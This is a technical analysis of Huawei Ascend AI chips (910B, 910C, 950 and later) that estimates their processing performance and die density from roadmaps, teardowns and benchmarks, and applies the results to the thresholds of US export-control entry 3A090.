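The speeds that Huawei announces for its newer chips convert directly to TPP. In his 2025 keynote, Xu gave the Ascend 950 a speed of 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4:

1,000 TFLOPS × 8 = 2,000 TFLOPS × 4 = 8,000

Lockwood's reference page *Ascend 910* adds that the 950's 8-bit formats run at twice the FP16 rate. FP16 should therefore reach about 500 TFLOPS, which multiplied by 16 bits also gives 8,000.

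Huawei revised the roadmap in September 2026. The newer figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, and the TPP columns are calculated from them.

| Chip | 2025 roadmap, FP8 / FP4 (PFLOPS) | 2026 roadmap, FP8 / FP4 (PFLOPS) | TPP from FP8 | TPP from FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
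| Ascend 960DT | 2 / 4, as a single 960 | 2 / 4 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Ascend 960PR | 2 / 4, as a single 960 | 2 / 8 | 16,000 | 32,000 if dense |
| Ascend 970 | 4 / 8 | 3.6 / 14 | 28,800 | 56,000 if dense |
| Ascend 980 | Not included | 7.2 / 28, preliminary | 57,600 | 112,000 if dense |

These values are approximate because the announced speeds are rounded. "1 PFLOPS" could mean 960 TFLOPS or 1,040.

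The 960PR is the first chip on the roadmap for which the number format makes a large difference. Its FP4 speed of 8 PFLOPS is four times its FP8 speed, where the usual ratio is two. Tom's Hardware does not specify whether the 8 PFLOPS figure is for dense or sparse matrices. If it is dense, the chip's TPP is 32,000. If it is sparse, the dense speed would be 4 PFLOPS and the TPP 16,000.

There is some reason to suspect that the 960PR's FP4 figure is sparse. Doubling a normal FP4 speed would make it exactly four times the FP8 speed, and the 960DT has the same FP8 speed but only half the FP4 speed. If the two versions share a compute die, as the two 950 versions do, it would be odd for only one to have extra FP4 circuitry. But Huawei plans to launch the 960PR two quarters after the 960DT, which would allow for a different die, and it intends the chip for inference, where short formats are most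 useful. Nvidia also favours FP4 in some designs, such as the R200, which in the same table is nearly three times as fast in FP4 inference as in FP8. Until Huawei publishes a datasheet, 16,000 is the safe minimum and 32,000 is possible. Both are far above 4,800, but the chip would be about equal to Nvidia's H200 at 16,000 and twice as fast at 32,000.

A chip's performance targets can change considerably in a year. Between its 2025 and 2026 plans, Huawei lowered the 970's planned FP8 speed by 10 per cent and raised its FP4 speed by 75 per cent. The chip's TPP was 32,000 in both formats under the 2025 plan. Under the 2026 plan, it rises to 56,000 if the FP4 figure is dense and falls to 28,800 if it is not.

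Dividing a Huawei system's total speed by its number of chips gives a partial check on the speed of a single chip. Huawei sells clusters of thousands of chips that work as one computer, called SuperPoDs, and states their speed in EFLOPS (thousands of PFLOPS). Xu put the Atlas 950 SuperPoD at 8 EFLOPS in FP8 with 8,192 chips, or 0.98 PFLOPS each. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) lists the same total for the Atlas 960E with 4,096 chips, or 1.95 PFLOPS each. According to DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var* (2026), the 960E reaches 16 EFLOPS in FP4. That is 3.9 PFLOPS per chip, which matches the 960DT but not the 960PR.

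Dividing a system's total speed by its number of chips confirms that the announced speeds are for complete chips, and it can show which version of the chip the system uses. It does not test whether those speeds are accurate, because Huawei presumably calculated the total by multiplying the speed of one chip by the number of chips.

Analysts use the same conversion to compare whole companies. Epoch AI divides each chip's TPP by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of units. The H100 reaches 989.5 TFLOPS in FP16, a TPP of about 15,800, so a 950 counts as roughly half an H100. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.07 million chips of the 950 series and 430,000 of the older 910C, which it converts to 880,000 H100 equivalents. A TPP of 8,000 for the 950 and about 12,500 for the 910C reproduces that total. The total depends on every 950 reaching the speed on the roadmap.

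### Errors that recur

The first 950PR product did not reach that speed. Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which went on sale in 2026, has an FP4 speed of 1.56 PFLOPS, according to TechRadar's *Huawei reveals its latest Nvidia H20 killer* (2026). Its TPP is therefore 6,240, 22 per cent below the roadmap value. The card also has 112 GB of memory instead of the roadmap's 128 GB. If all 750,000 of the 950PRs in Epoch AI's estimate ran at the card's speed, Huawei's estimated output for the year would fall by about 83,000 H100 equivalents, or more than nine per cent.

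The core-count method suggests that the card may be slower because some of its cores are switched off. Lockwood lists 36 cores for the 950. If each still performs 8,192 FP16 matrix operations per cycle, a speed of 500 TFLOPS requires a clock of about 1.7 GHz, close to that of the 910B. Switching off eight cores would reduce 2 PFLOPS to 1.56, which matches the card's speed. The match could be a coincidence, since 2 PFLOPS is a round number and a slower clock would have the same effect. But Huawei sold the 910B with different numbers of active cores, so it could plausibly have done the same with the 950.

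Huawei's comparisons with other companies' chips are even less useful as specifications. TechRadar relays a claim that the Atlas 350 is 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. Dividing the Atlas 350's speed by 2.87 gives about 544 TFLOPS for the H20, which matches neither its FP16 peak of 148 nor its FP8 peak of 296. The H20 does not support FP4.

Model names cause a different kind of mistake. "Ascend 910" covers five first-generation models, and sources give at least three FP16 speeds for it. Xue and colleagues use 256 TFLOPS, which matches 32 cores at 1.0 GHz if one rounds 8,192 operations per core per cycle to 8,000. Huawei's *Atlas AI Computing Solution Data* (2021) lists 280 TFLOPS for a training card with the chip, and CSET gives 320 TFLOPS for the fastest model. All three figures can be correct because they may describe different models.

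The figure of 280 TFLOPS is especially easy to attribute to the wrong chip, because it is also the official speed of the 910B4, a second-generation chip from a different foundry. Memory is often a better way to tell models apart than speed. The 910B4 has 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 800 gigabytes per second, while the other three 910B chips have 64 GB and 1,600 gigabytes per second. If a document mentions only a "910B", the chip's speed could be between 280 and 400 TFLOPS.

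The trade press has also confused the die with the package. In *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, Tom's Hardware admits that it had mistaken the 910C, which has two compute dies, for a chip with one after seeing a photograph of that die. The outlet put the complete chip at 780 TFLOPS, while its *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* rounds the figure to 800. Xu's figure of up to 300 PFLOPS for 384 chips comes to 781 TFLOPS each, so 780 is clearly the speed of the package.

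The 950 also has two compute dies, so its 36 cores could be the count for each die or for the whole package. If each die had 36, the package would have 72 cores and would need a clock of only 0.85 GHz, about half the 910B's, to reach its announced speed. It is much more likely that the whole package has 36 cores.

Press reports can introduce errors that are not in their sources. CSET attributed half of an 80 TFLOPS gain to a faster clock and a quarter to an additional vector unit. Williams, in *Huawei claimed that its AI chip is faster than Nvidia's A100*, reported these shares as speed increases of 50 and 25 per cent. The clock's share was 40 TFLOPS, or 12.5 per cent of the original chip's speed.

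The H200's FP8 speed is just under 2 PFLOPS dense and 4 PFLOPS with sparsity. Tom's Hardware's article on the 2026 roadmap compares the sparse figure with the 960DT's 2 PFLOPS and concludes that Huawei's 2027 chip will be well behind a product from 2023. If Huawei's figure is dense, the two chips are about equally fast in FP8.

Repetition makes such figures look better supported than they are. Tom's Hardware and DonanımHaber give the same speeds for the 960 because both reported on the same presentation, and the 2 PFLOPS that Epoch AI uses for the 950PR is the figure Xu announced in 2025. Independent support has to come from another kind of document, such as a driver manual that gives a core count and a clock speed. TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct* lists both as "Not specified" for the 950.

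## Examining and testing a chip in hand

Documents rarely give an Ascend chip's die area, and nearly all the published speeds come from Huawei. Someone with a sample can do better. A lab can open the package, measure the silicon and usually work out who made it. A programmer can run a calculation of known size and time it. The lab normally destroys the chip, so with only one sample the timing has to come first. (BIS's guidance on Chinese chips makes some allowance for technical testing.)

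### Opening the package

A teardown usually begins with an X-ray, which shows how many pieces of silicon, or dies, the package contains and where they sit. The lab then takes off the lid, strips away the packaging material with heat or acid, photographs each die under a microscope, and calculates its area from the outline. Die area is the hardest input to find in documents, but after a teardown it is one of the most certain. On a die of 21 by 31 millimetres, an error of a tenth of a millimetre on both sides changes the area by less than one per cent.

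Removing the upper layers of wiring exposes the layout underneath. Cores are easy to recognise as repeated blocks, so an analyst can count them, including any the manufacturer has switched off. Many dies also carry a part number. TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* lists the original 910's die as the Hi1980 and describes a study of its manufacturing process, wiring layers, memory cells and production cost.

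To identify the process, the lab slices through the die and measures its smallest features with an electron microscope. One useful measurement is the metal pitch, the distance between neighbouring wires in the densest layer. Two foundries' "7 nm" processes have different pitches and layers, so the lab can compare the die's with those of chips whose maker it already knows.

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, opened a teardown laboratory in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab* reports that the lab's first published result was a metal pitch of 32.5 nm for SMIC's N+3 process, measured on a Huawei phone chip. Notebookcheck, a hardware site, reports a pitch of about 40 nm for a chip made on TSMC's N6 process. Metal pitch distinguishes the two processes much better than transistor density, which SemiAnalysis estimates at 113 million per square millimetre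 for N+3 and 108 million for N6. Analysts think SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, so a lab that opens one can now compare its measurements with those from the phone chip.

### What the teardowns found

An enthusiast who posts as Kurnalsalts published photographs of the 910 and 910B dies. According to Tom's Hardware, the 910B's compute die measures 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres, or about 666 square millimetres, and has 25 cores. The original 910's die measures 456 square millimetres and has 32 cores.

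Working from documents, CSET had proposed that the chip used either a similar die with its failed cores switched off or a smaller die. Neither explanation fits this result, because the new die was 46 per cent larger and had fewer cores, most of which Huawei left on.

Tom's Hardware suggested that the extra silicon might be due to SMIC's process packing transistors less densely than TSMC's, or to Huawei making each core much larger, though it thought the second unlikely. The density explanation fails for any 910B die made on TSMC's 7 nm lines, and there is good evidence that many were. On-chip memory may account for part of the increase. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a 192-megabyte shared cache for the 910B, which would take up a lot of room.

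| Chip | Compute dies | Total compute area (mm²) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 1 | 456 | Die photographs, in agreement with CSET |
| Ascend 910B | 1 | 666 | Die photographs |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | About 1,330 | Epoch AI's figure of about 665 per die |
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 2 | About 800 | Epoch AI's figure of about 400 per die |

Most early accounts said SMIC made Huawei's 910B, but in October 2024 TechInsights concluded that TSMC had made the die it examined. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* doubted this, arguing that no intermediary could have passed off such a complex design to TSMC as its own. The article also reported that Huawei had told Bloomberg the 910B did not exist.

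TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had completed its initial analyses of the 910C. On 3 October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported TechInsights' findings that TSMC had made the logic dies and that the memory was an older generation of HBM, with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. The firm had found foreign parts in several samples. Press reports earlier that year had said that SMIC made the 910C's compute die.

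TSMC did not dispute the result. In a statement quoted in Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, it said the die was the one "analyzed by this organization in October 2024" and not a newer one, and that production had since stopped. TechInsights had studied the 910B in 2024, so TSMC was in effect confirming that the two products share a die. The 910B's measured die area can therefore be used for each half of the 910C.

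An examiner can also check the memory against other figures. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) calculate that 13 million HBM stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight each. With 128 GB in the package, each stack holds 16 GB. Epoch AI describes Huawei's Samsung stockpile as mostly eight-layer HBM2E stacks, which normally hold 16 GB.

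### What a teardown cannot show

A die photograph of a 910B shows 25 cores even if only 20 of them work. Manufacturers test each die and disable the bad cores with tiny fuses or in firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip), and neither is easy to detect in a photograph. At the same clock speed, a chip with 25 working cores has 25% more performance than one with 20.

Clock speed isn't visible either. The designer chooses it after seeing how fast the finished dies can run within their power and heat limits, and can change it later without altering the silicon. Huawei's Atlas 350 card falls short of the roadmap in memory bandwidth as well as in FP4 speed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, its memory reaches 1.4 terabytes per second, instead of the 1.6 planned for its 950PR chip. A lab probably couldn't explain the shortfall from a photograph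 of the die.

Samples of the same chip also differ. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, usable in either the 910B or the 910C, and that SMIC made others. A lab that finds TSMC dies in one 910C therefore learns little about other 910Cs. Labs don't get random samples, but even a lab that opened five 910Cs at random would find only TSMC dies about one time in twenty if SMIC had supplied 45 per cent of all 910Cs.

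SMIC's share is disputed. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, raises the possibility that TSMC made nearly all the 910B and 910C dies. Patel and colleagues' estimates are consistent with this. They put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips would need roughly two million dies, fewer than TSMC supplied. But they expected the TSMC stock to run out by about mid-2026, so teardowns from 2025 are weak evidence about chips that Huawei packaged later.

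### Timing a matrix multiplication

The usual way to measure an AI chip's speed is to have it multiply two very large matrices. If one has M rows and K columns and the other has K rows and N columns, the answer has M × N entries, each of which takes K multiply-accumulates. Counting two operations for each of those:

Measured speed = 2 × M × N × K ÷ time

Multiplying two matrices that each have 16,384 rows and columns takes about 8.8 trillion operations. If the chip finishes in 29.3 milliseconds, it has run at 300 TFLOPS.

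The test is simple, but a careless tester can easily get a speed that is too high. A program hands the work to the accelerator and then carries on, so a timer that doesn't wait for the answer measures only the handover. The software might use a shorter number format than the tester asked for. It might also use Strassen's method, a shortcut that replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven. A chip running at 263 TFLOPS would then appear to reach 300, because the formula counts operations that the chip never performed. Checking the answer against a trusted calculation catches some of these errors, but it doesn't reveal the use of Strassen's method.

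Errors in the other direction are more common. The first few runs are slow while the software loads and compiles, so testers discard them. The matrices also have to be large enough, for a reason that the roofline model explains. In this model, a chip's speed depends on operational intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory:

Attainable speed = the lower of peak speed and (operational intensity × memory bandwidth)

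For square FP16 matrices with N rows, the formula that Xue and colleagues use simplifies to N ÷ 4 operations per byte. They list the 910B's peak as 294.9 TFLOPS and its memory bandwidth as 1.6 terabytes per second, so the chip needs about 184 operations per byte to keep its matrix units busy. In theory, matrices with more than about 740 rows exceed that threshold, and tests normally use matrices with thousands of rows.

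When a chip multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers, it uses each entry of the matrix only once, so in FP32 it performs about half an operation per byte. The model then gives a ceiling of 0.8 TFLOPS, which faster matrix units would not raise. In their earlier SGEMM-cube paper, Xue and colleagues calculated that Huawei's 910A needs about 213 operations per byte to reach its peak, compared with 153 for Nvidia's A100. A program that keeps an A100 fully occupied may therefore leave the 910A waiting for data.

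### Measured speeds of the 910B and 910C

*Ascend to Science*, from Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, contains some of the most useful independent measurements of these chips. It tests whether AI accelerators can run scientific software, using 23 basic calculations. It checks that the results are correct and averages at least three runs after a warm-up.

| Calculation | 910B (TFLOPS) | 910C, one die (TFLOPS) | Main limit |
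|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix by matrix, FP16 | 259 | 324 | Matrix units |
| Matrix by matrix, complex numbers | About 65 | 81 | Matrix units, plus the work of rearranging the data |
| Matrix by vector, FP32 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.7 to 1.5 | Memory bandwidth |

The 910C's 324 TFLOPS is for one of its two dies. Xue and colleagues describe it as 85.5 per cent of the FP16 peak, which they list as 378.9 TFLOPS per die. Comparing the 324 with the advertised 780 TFLOPS for the whole package would wrongly suggest that the chip reaches only 42 per cent of its peak. The 910B reached a slightly higher share of its peak, at 88 per cent.

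Those percentages depend on which units the peak includes. The 910B in the study has 20 cores, and 20 × 8,192 × 1.8 GHz is 294.9 TFLOPS, so the researchers counted only the matrix units. Huawei also counts the vector units and gets 313 TFLOPS for what appears to be the same model, the 910B3. Both chips reach about 83 per cent of Huawei's peak figures.

The study also supports CSET's correction of the 910B3's clock speed from 1.65 to 1.8 GHz, because only the higher speed produces the listed peak. This does not prove the correction, since the researchers may have taken that peak from Huawei's documentation. Their measurement of 259 TFLOPS is consistent with either speed, because even at 1.65 GHz the chip would have a matrix peak of 270 TFLOPS.

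A measured speed gives only a rough estimate of an unknown peak, because Ascend chips do not always reach about 85 per cent of it. On the same 910C die, multiplication in HF32 (a Huawei format for 32-bit data) reached only 69.7 per cent of its peak. Dividing the 910B's 259 TFLOPS by 0.88 gives a peak of 294 TFLOPS, or a TPP of about 4,700, while dividing it by 0.70 gives 370 TFLOPS, or a TPP of about 5,900. The assumed fraction therefore determines whether the estimate falls below or above the main legal limit of 4,800.

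### Why a benchmark can prove only that a chip is fast

A chip cannot run faster than its theoretical peak. A correct measurement of dense multiplication is therefore a lower bound on that peak, and multiplying it by the bit length gives a lower bound on TPP:

300 TFLOPS × 16 bits = 4,800

A chip that sustains 300 TFLOPS in FP16 has reached the limit in 3A090.a, and its real TPP must be at least a little higher. The equivalent speeds are 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 1,200 TOPS at 4 bits. The tester doesn't need the core count, the clock speed or any document from the designer. Testing more formats can only raise the lower bound on TPP, since the rule uses the highest result.

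One die of the 910C is enough to put the chip above the 4,800 TPP threshold. That die's 324 TFLOPS gives a TPP of at least 5,184, without counting the other die.

The 910B's measured 259 TFLOPS gives a lower bound of 4,144 on its TPP, which doesn't show whether the TPP is above 4,800. The matrix units alone have a theoretical TPP of 4,718, while Huawei's figure, which includes the vector units, gives 5,008, and the measurement is consistent with both. Repeating the test more carefully would not show whether the TPP is above 4,800, because a matrix multiplication hardly uses the vector units.

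Combining the benchmark with the teardown does better, because a minimum TPP and a measured area give a minimum performance density:

4,144 ÷ 666 = 6.2

For a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600, a density of 5.92 is enough for 3A090.a, the stricter paragraph. The 910B therefore falls under it whatever its exact peak, provided the chip has no other logic die that counts. But the margin is thin. The original 910 had a separate input/output die, and if the 910B has one with non-planar transistors, a die larger than about 34 square millimetres would bring the chip's minimum density below 5.92. The chip would still fall at least under 3A090.b, which requires a density of only 1.6 at this TPP, unless the additional silicon exceeded about 1,900 square millimetres. A lab classifying the chip should measure and identify the small dies as well as the large one.

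A slow result doesn't prove that a chip is slow, because a fast chip can run slowly for many reasons. *SMC-AI* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers wanted to simulate atoms on Ascend chips with a program written for Nvidia's. In a straightforward version, the central calculation took 83 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds on an A800. The program jumped around in memory and branched frequently, and the Ascend chip handles both badly. After the researchers redesigned the method, 2,048 Ascend chips processed 37.7 billion atom-steps per second. That is about 1.7 times as many per chip as they got from A100s with the same method, though on a much larger simulation. Someone who saw only the first result might have thought the hardware was thousands of times slower than it was.

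Proving that a chip is below a limit requires an upper bound on its performance, which has to come from its design. A die photograph gives the greatest possible number of cores. Microbenchmarks, such as those that SemiAnalysis published for the 950PR in October 2026, time very small tasks and can help show how much a core does in each cycle. The bound also depends on the highest clock speed the chip can run at, and the tester has to be sure that no firmware setting is limiting it. With all 25 cores on, a 910B would stay below 300 TFLOPS only if its clock never exceeded about 1.38 GHz, but Huawei's own documents list at least 1.5 GHz.

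Renting a chip through a cloud service avoids the problem of obtaining one, but the tester may not know which chip model the service is using. When Huawei offered a DeepSeek model on its ModelArts Studio service in January 2025, it did not specify which Ascend chips it was using.

### Tests on whole AI models

Buyers care less about matrix multiplication than about how quickly a chip can run a real model. That speed also depends on memory, networking and software, so it is a less direct measure of TPP. The software can also improve quickly. *DeepSeekv4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes significant gains in the weeks after one model's release. Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to achieve less in practice than their specifications suggest, because Huawei's programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's.

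Huawei's own results look better. In 2025 it published a paper with SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI start-up, on the CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 910Cs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*, the paper found that the system ran DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, faster than Nvidia's H800 and H100. This is decent evidence that good engineers can get strong results from Ascend hardware, but much weaker evidence about a single chip. Huawei had an interest in the outcome and knew the hardware better than any customer would, and the result includes the benefit of an unusually large network. Rankings in such comparisons can also depend on whether one divides the output by the number of chips, by their peak speed or by neither.

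A less favourable but much better known figure, attributed to researchers at DeepSeek, is that the 910C delivers 60 per cent of the H100's performance. The earliest traceable version is a post on X by Yuchen Jin, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*. Jin was writing about inference, the running of a trained model, and cited "developers experience" as the basis for the figure. Jin added that hand-written code would make the chip faster. The article called Jin an AI industry figure and did not mention any position at DeepSeek.

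Later accounts presented this as a laboratory result. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* attributes it to testing by DeepSeek and refers to "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin". TrendForce and The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* both cite AGI Hunt, a Chinese outlet that publishes on WeChat, for the attribution to DeepSeek. Jin's post has "CUNN", presumably a misspelling of CANN, and the later Tom's Hardware article has the same error, which suggests a common origin. XPU.pub mentions DeepSeek reports that were later deleted, so there may have been a separate test, but it says the details are unavailable.

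None of these accounts gives the model, the number format or the number of requests the chips were handling at once, and the expected ratio depends heavily on all three. Based on peak FP16 speed, the 910C should reach about 79 per cent of an H100's performance (780 TFLOPS against 989.5). XPU.pub considered 60 per cent consistent with the two chips' 16-bit peaks, but that would require a 910C peak of only about 590 TFLOPS. If memory bandwidth were the limit, the 910C should nearly match the H100 (3.2 terabytes per second against 3.35). If the H100 were using FP8 and the 910C FP16, the ratio would be 39 per cent. A result of 60 per cent is compatible with a mixture of these conditions and is only weak evidence for any one of them.

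An analyst also cannot get a TPP from the 60 per cent figure. Sixty per cent of the H100's TPP is about 9,500, roughly a quarter less than the 12,500 calculated from the 910C's announced speed.

The figure has nonetheless entered the policy debate as a general measure of the chip. McGuire uses it to argue that Nvidia's H200 is far better for training than anything else available in China, although Jin's post gave it for inference. McGuire later writes that the H100 is 60 per cent better than the 910C in real-world performance, but if the 910C reaches 60 per cent of the H100's speed, the H100 is 67 per cent faster. The mistake over the workload is probably more serious, and it may make Huawei's chip look better than it is. The later Tom's Hardware article quotes Jin as calling reliability in long training runs a critical weakness of Chinese chips, which a test of inference speed would not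 reveal.

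## Turning estimates into a classification

The documents, die photographs and speed tests for Huawei's Ascend chips give several possible values for almost every input to the classification. Under entry 3A090 of the US control list, the result depends only on which side of a few limits a chip is on, so poor estimates can still give a firm classification. But if a limit falls within an estimate's margin of error, even one of five per cent, the estimate does not show which side of that limit the chip is on.

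### Working with ranges

A classifier can handle the disagreements in four steps:

1. Identify the exact model. Write down every value that anyone has given for each input, with its source and, if possible, where that source got it.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest TPP. If any part of that range is between 1,600 and 4,800, calculate the range of performance density as well, dividing the lowest TPP by the largest plausible area and the highest TPP by the smallest.
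3. See which paragraphs of 3A090 the ranges touch. If they touch only one, stop.
4. If they touch more than one, find the value of each uncertain input at which the answer would change, and compare it with the evidence.

For die area, the value in step 4 is the break-even area:

Break-even area = TPP ÷ 5.92

A data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 falls under paragraph .a, the stricter one, if the total area of its logic dies is no larger than its TPP divided by 5.92. If only the area is known, multiplying it by 5.92 gives the TPP at which the chip enters .a.

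Some uncertainties are a choice between two values, and averaging them makes no sense. The 910B3, for example, has a TPP of about 4,719 if only its matrix units count and 5,013 if its vector units count too. The average, 4,866, is above the limit of 4,800 but is not the chip's TPP under either reading of the rule.

The table applies the method to three chips. It assumes that the only logic die that counts in a 910B is the 666-square-millimetre compute die shown in published photographs, and that the 910C has two of these compute dies.

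| Chip | Assumption | TPP | Density | Break-even area (mm²) | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B3 | Both kinds of unit, 1.8 GHz | 5,013 | 7.53 | Not needed | .a |
| 910B3 | Matrix units only, 1.8 GHz | 4,719 | 7.09 | 797 | .a |
| 910B3 | Both kinds of unit, 1.65 GHz | 4,596 | 6.90 | 776 | .a |
| 910B4 | Huawei's figure of 280 TFLOPS | 4,480 | 6.73 | 757 | .a |
| 910B4 | Both kinds of unit, 1.5 GHz | 4,178 | 6.28 | 706 | .a |
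| 910B4 | Matrix units only, 1.5 GHz | 3,932 | 5.91 | 664 | .b |
| 910C | 24 cores in the whole package, 1.8 GHz | 6,016 | 4.52 | Not needed | .a |
| 910C | 800 TFLOPS | 12,800 | 9.62 | Not needed | .a |

### The 910B3: which units count

On TPP alone, the 910B3's classification depends on whether one counts its vector units along with its matrix units. The matrix units fall 81 short of the 4,800 threshold, and the vector units add 295.

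The wording of the rule favours adding the vector units' performance to that of the matrix units. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's technical note, the classifier calculates a TPP for each processing unit on the chip and sums them. Only multiply-accumulates count, but Ascend's vector units evidently can perform them. Xue and colleagues give 9.2 TFLOPS in FP32 for the vector units of a 20-core 910B, on a calculation that multiplies each number in a list by a constant and adds the result to a second list. In FP16 the speed should double to 18.4 TFLOPS. Adding the matrix units' 294.9 TFLOPS gives 313.3, close to Huawei's own figure of 313.

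The width of the vector units gives the same result. Liu and colleagues describe them as 2,048 bits wide, enough for 128 FP16 numbers at once. At two operations per number, the two units in each core perform 512 operations per cycle, the same number that CSET's formula adds to the matrix unit's 8,192.

The note is based on the theoretical maximum of each unit, so a chip does not have to run all its units at full speed together. The objection that chips never do so would also be weaker for Ascend, because its matrix and vector units can work at the same time, as Wang and colleagues showed. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on speeding up the attention step of language models on Ascend chips, reports that the two kinds of core have to exchange data through the chip's shared cache and main memory. This makes it hard for a program to keep both busy, but it doesn't lower the theoretical peak.

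The note also assumes that a chip's speed is the highest value the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure". "Annual" is presumably a misprint for "manual". If so, the technical documents in which CSET found the 313 TFLOPS figure should qualify, and the TPP is 313 × 16, or 5,008. A classifier who starts from this claimed speed doesn't need the disputed clock speed.

The best argument for leaving the vector units out is that Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a licence, although counting its general-purpose cores would have put it over a limit. But Nvidia lists the speeds of its matrix units and general-purpose cores separately, while Huawei advertises the sum of its two kinds of unit. A classifier could therefore accept Nvidia's practice and still have to use 313 TFLOPS for the 910B3. The case for 5,008 is fairly strong, though BIS has not published an answer for this chip.

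The 910B3's performance density is 7.09 even with the matrix units alone, well above the 5.92 threshold. The chip would drop to .b only if the vector units did not count and the package also held more than 131 square millimetres of other logic with non-planar transistors.

### The 910B4: how much silicon would change the answer

The 910B4 is slower, and its total processing performance is below 4,800 on any reading of its documents. Its performance density therefore determines which paragraph of the rule applies, so whoever classifies the chip needs the full list of inputs.

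| Input | Values | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Active cores | 20 | Huawei's documents, through CSET |
| Clock speed | 1.5 or 1.65 GHz | Huawei's documents, which disagree |
| Operations per core per cycle | 8,192 or 8,704 | The design of the core, without or with its vector units |
| Claimed speed | 280 TFLOPS | Huawei's documents, through CSET |
| Area of the compute die | 666 mm² | Photographs of a 910B of unknown version |
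| Area of any other logic die that counts | 0 to about 170 mm² | A guess from the original 910 |

The extreme estimates put the TPP between 3,932 and 4,596 and the total area between 666 and about 836 square millimetres, so the density could be anywhere from 4.7 to 6.9. The chip could therefore fall under either .a or .b, but it cannot fall outside the entry. At a TPP of 4,480, it would need 2,800 square millimetres of logic for its density to drop to 1.6, more than three times what a single die can have.

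The claimed speed of 280 TFLOPS gives a TPP of 4,480 and a break-even area of 757 square millimetres. The photographed die is 12 per cent smaller than the break-even area. Measurement error alone could explain the difference only if the true width and height were both more than 6 per cent larger than those measured from the photographs, and a careful examiner should not make an error that large.

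The lowest estimate for the 910B4 in the first table is 5.91, just under the density limit. An error of a tenth of a millimetre in the die's dimensions could put it on either side of the limit. But this estimate deserves little weight because it combines the slower clock speed with the smaller count of units. Even with all its units, a 910B4 at 1.5 GHz would reach only 261 TFLOPS, and Huawei claims 280. Setting every input to its lowest value can produce a combination that contradicts a figure already on the list.

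The area could also be wrong if the photographed die is not typical. Both TSMC and SMIC appear to have made 910B dies, and the design could have changed size when it moved between foundries. The other foundry's version would have to be about 14 per cent larger than the photographed die to reach 757 square millimetres.

The answer could more realistically change if the 910B4 has a separate input/output die. The original 910 has one, called Nimbus, and Tom's Hardware describes both the 910 and the 910B as using several pieces of silicon. CSET left Nimbus out of its area figure because it was made on a mature 16 nm process. But 16 nm processes generally make non-planar transistors, so Nimbus would count under the legal definition. Huawei gave Nimbus's area as 168 square millimetres in a 2019 conference presentation. A 910B4 with a similar die would have about 834 square millimetres of logic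 and a density of 5.37, which would put it under .b. Any such die larger than about 91 square millimetres would also put the chip under .b.

The 910B probably has no such die. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper by Huawei and SiliconFlow, describes what is evidently the 910C as having two compute dies, each with its own transceivers for the network that links the chips. TSMC's statement about the teardown of the 910C implies that the 910B uses the same die. If Huawei had already moved these functions onto the compute die, it would have had less need for a second die, which would also help explain why the new compute die is so much larger than the old one. However, the paper's diagram is a logical overview and may leave out parts of the package. The 910B4 most likely falls under .a, and an X-ray of the package would settle this better than a more precise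 measurement of the main die.

### The 910C: a twofold disagreement

Published performance figures for the 910C differ by a factor of two. The core count in Huawei's documents fell from 50 to 24, which CSET took to mean a return to the 910B's specifications, but later sources describe a chip about twice as fast as the 910B.

| Source | Cores in the package | FP16 speed (TFLOPS) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
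| Earlier documents, through CSET | 50 | 783, calculated at 1.8 GHz | 12,534 |
| Later documents, as CSET read them | 24 | 376, calculated at 1.8 GHz | 6,016 |
| *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* and *AMLA* | 48 | 752, calculated at 1.8 GHz | 12,032 |
| Xue and colleagues | 50 | 758, matrix units only | 12,125 |
| Huawei's figure for 384 chips, divided by 384 | Not given | 781 | About 12,500 |

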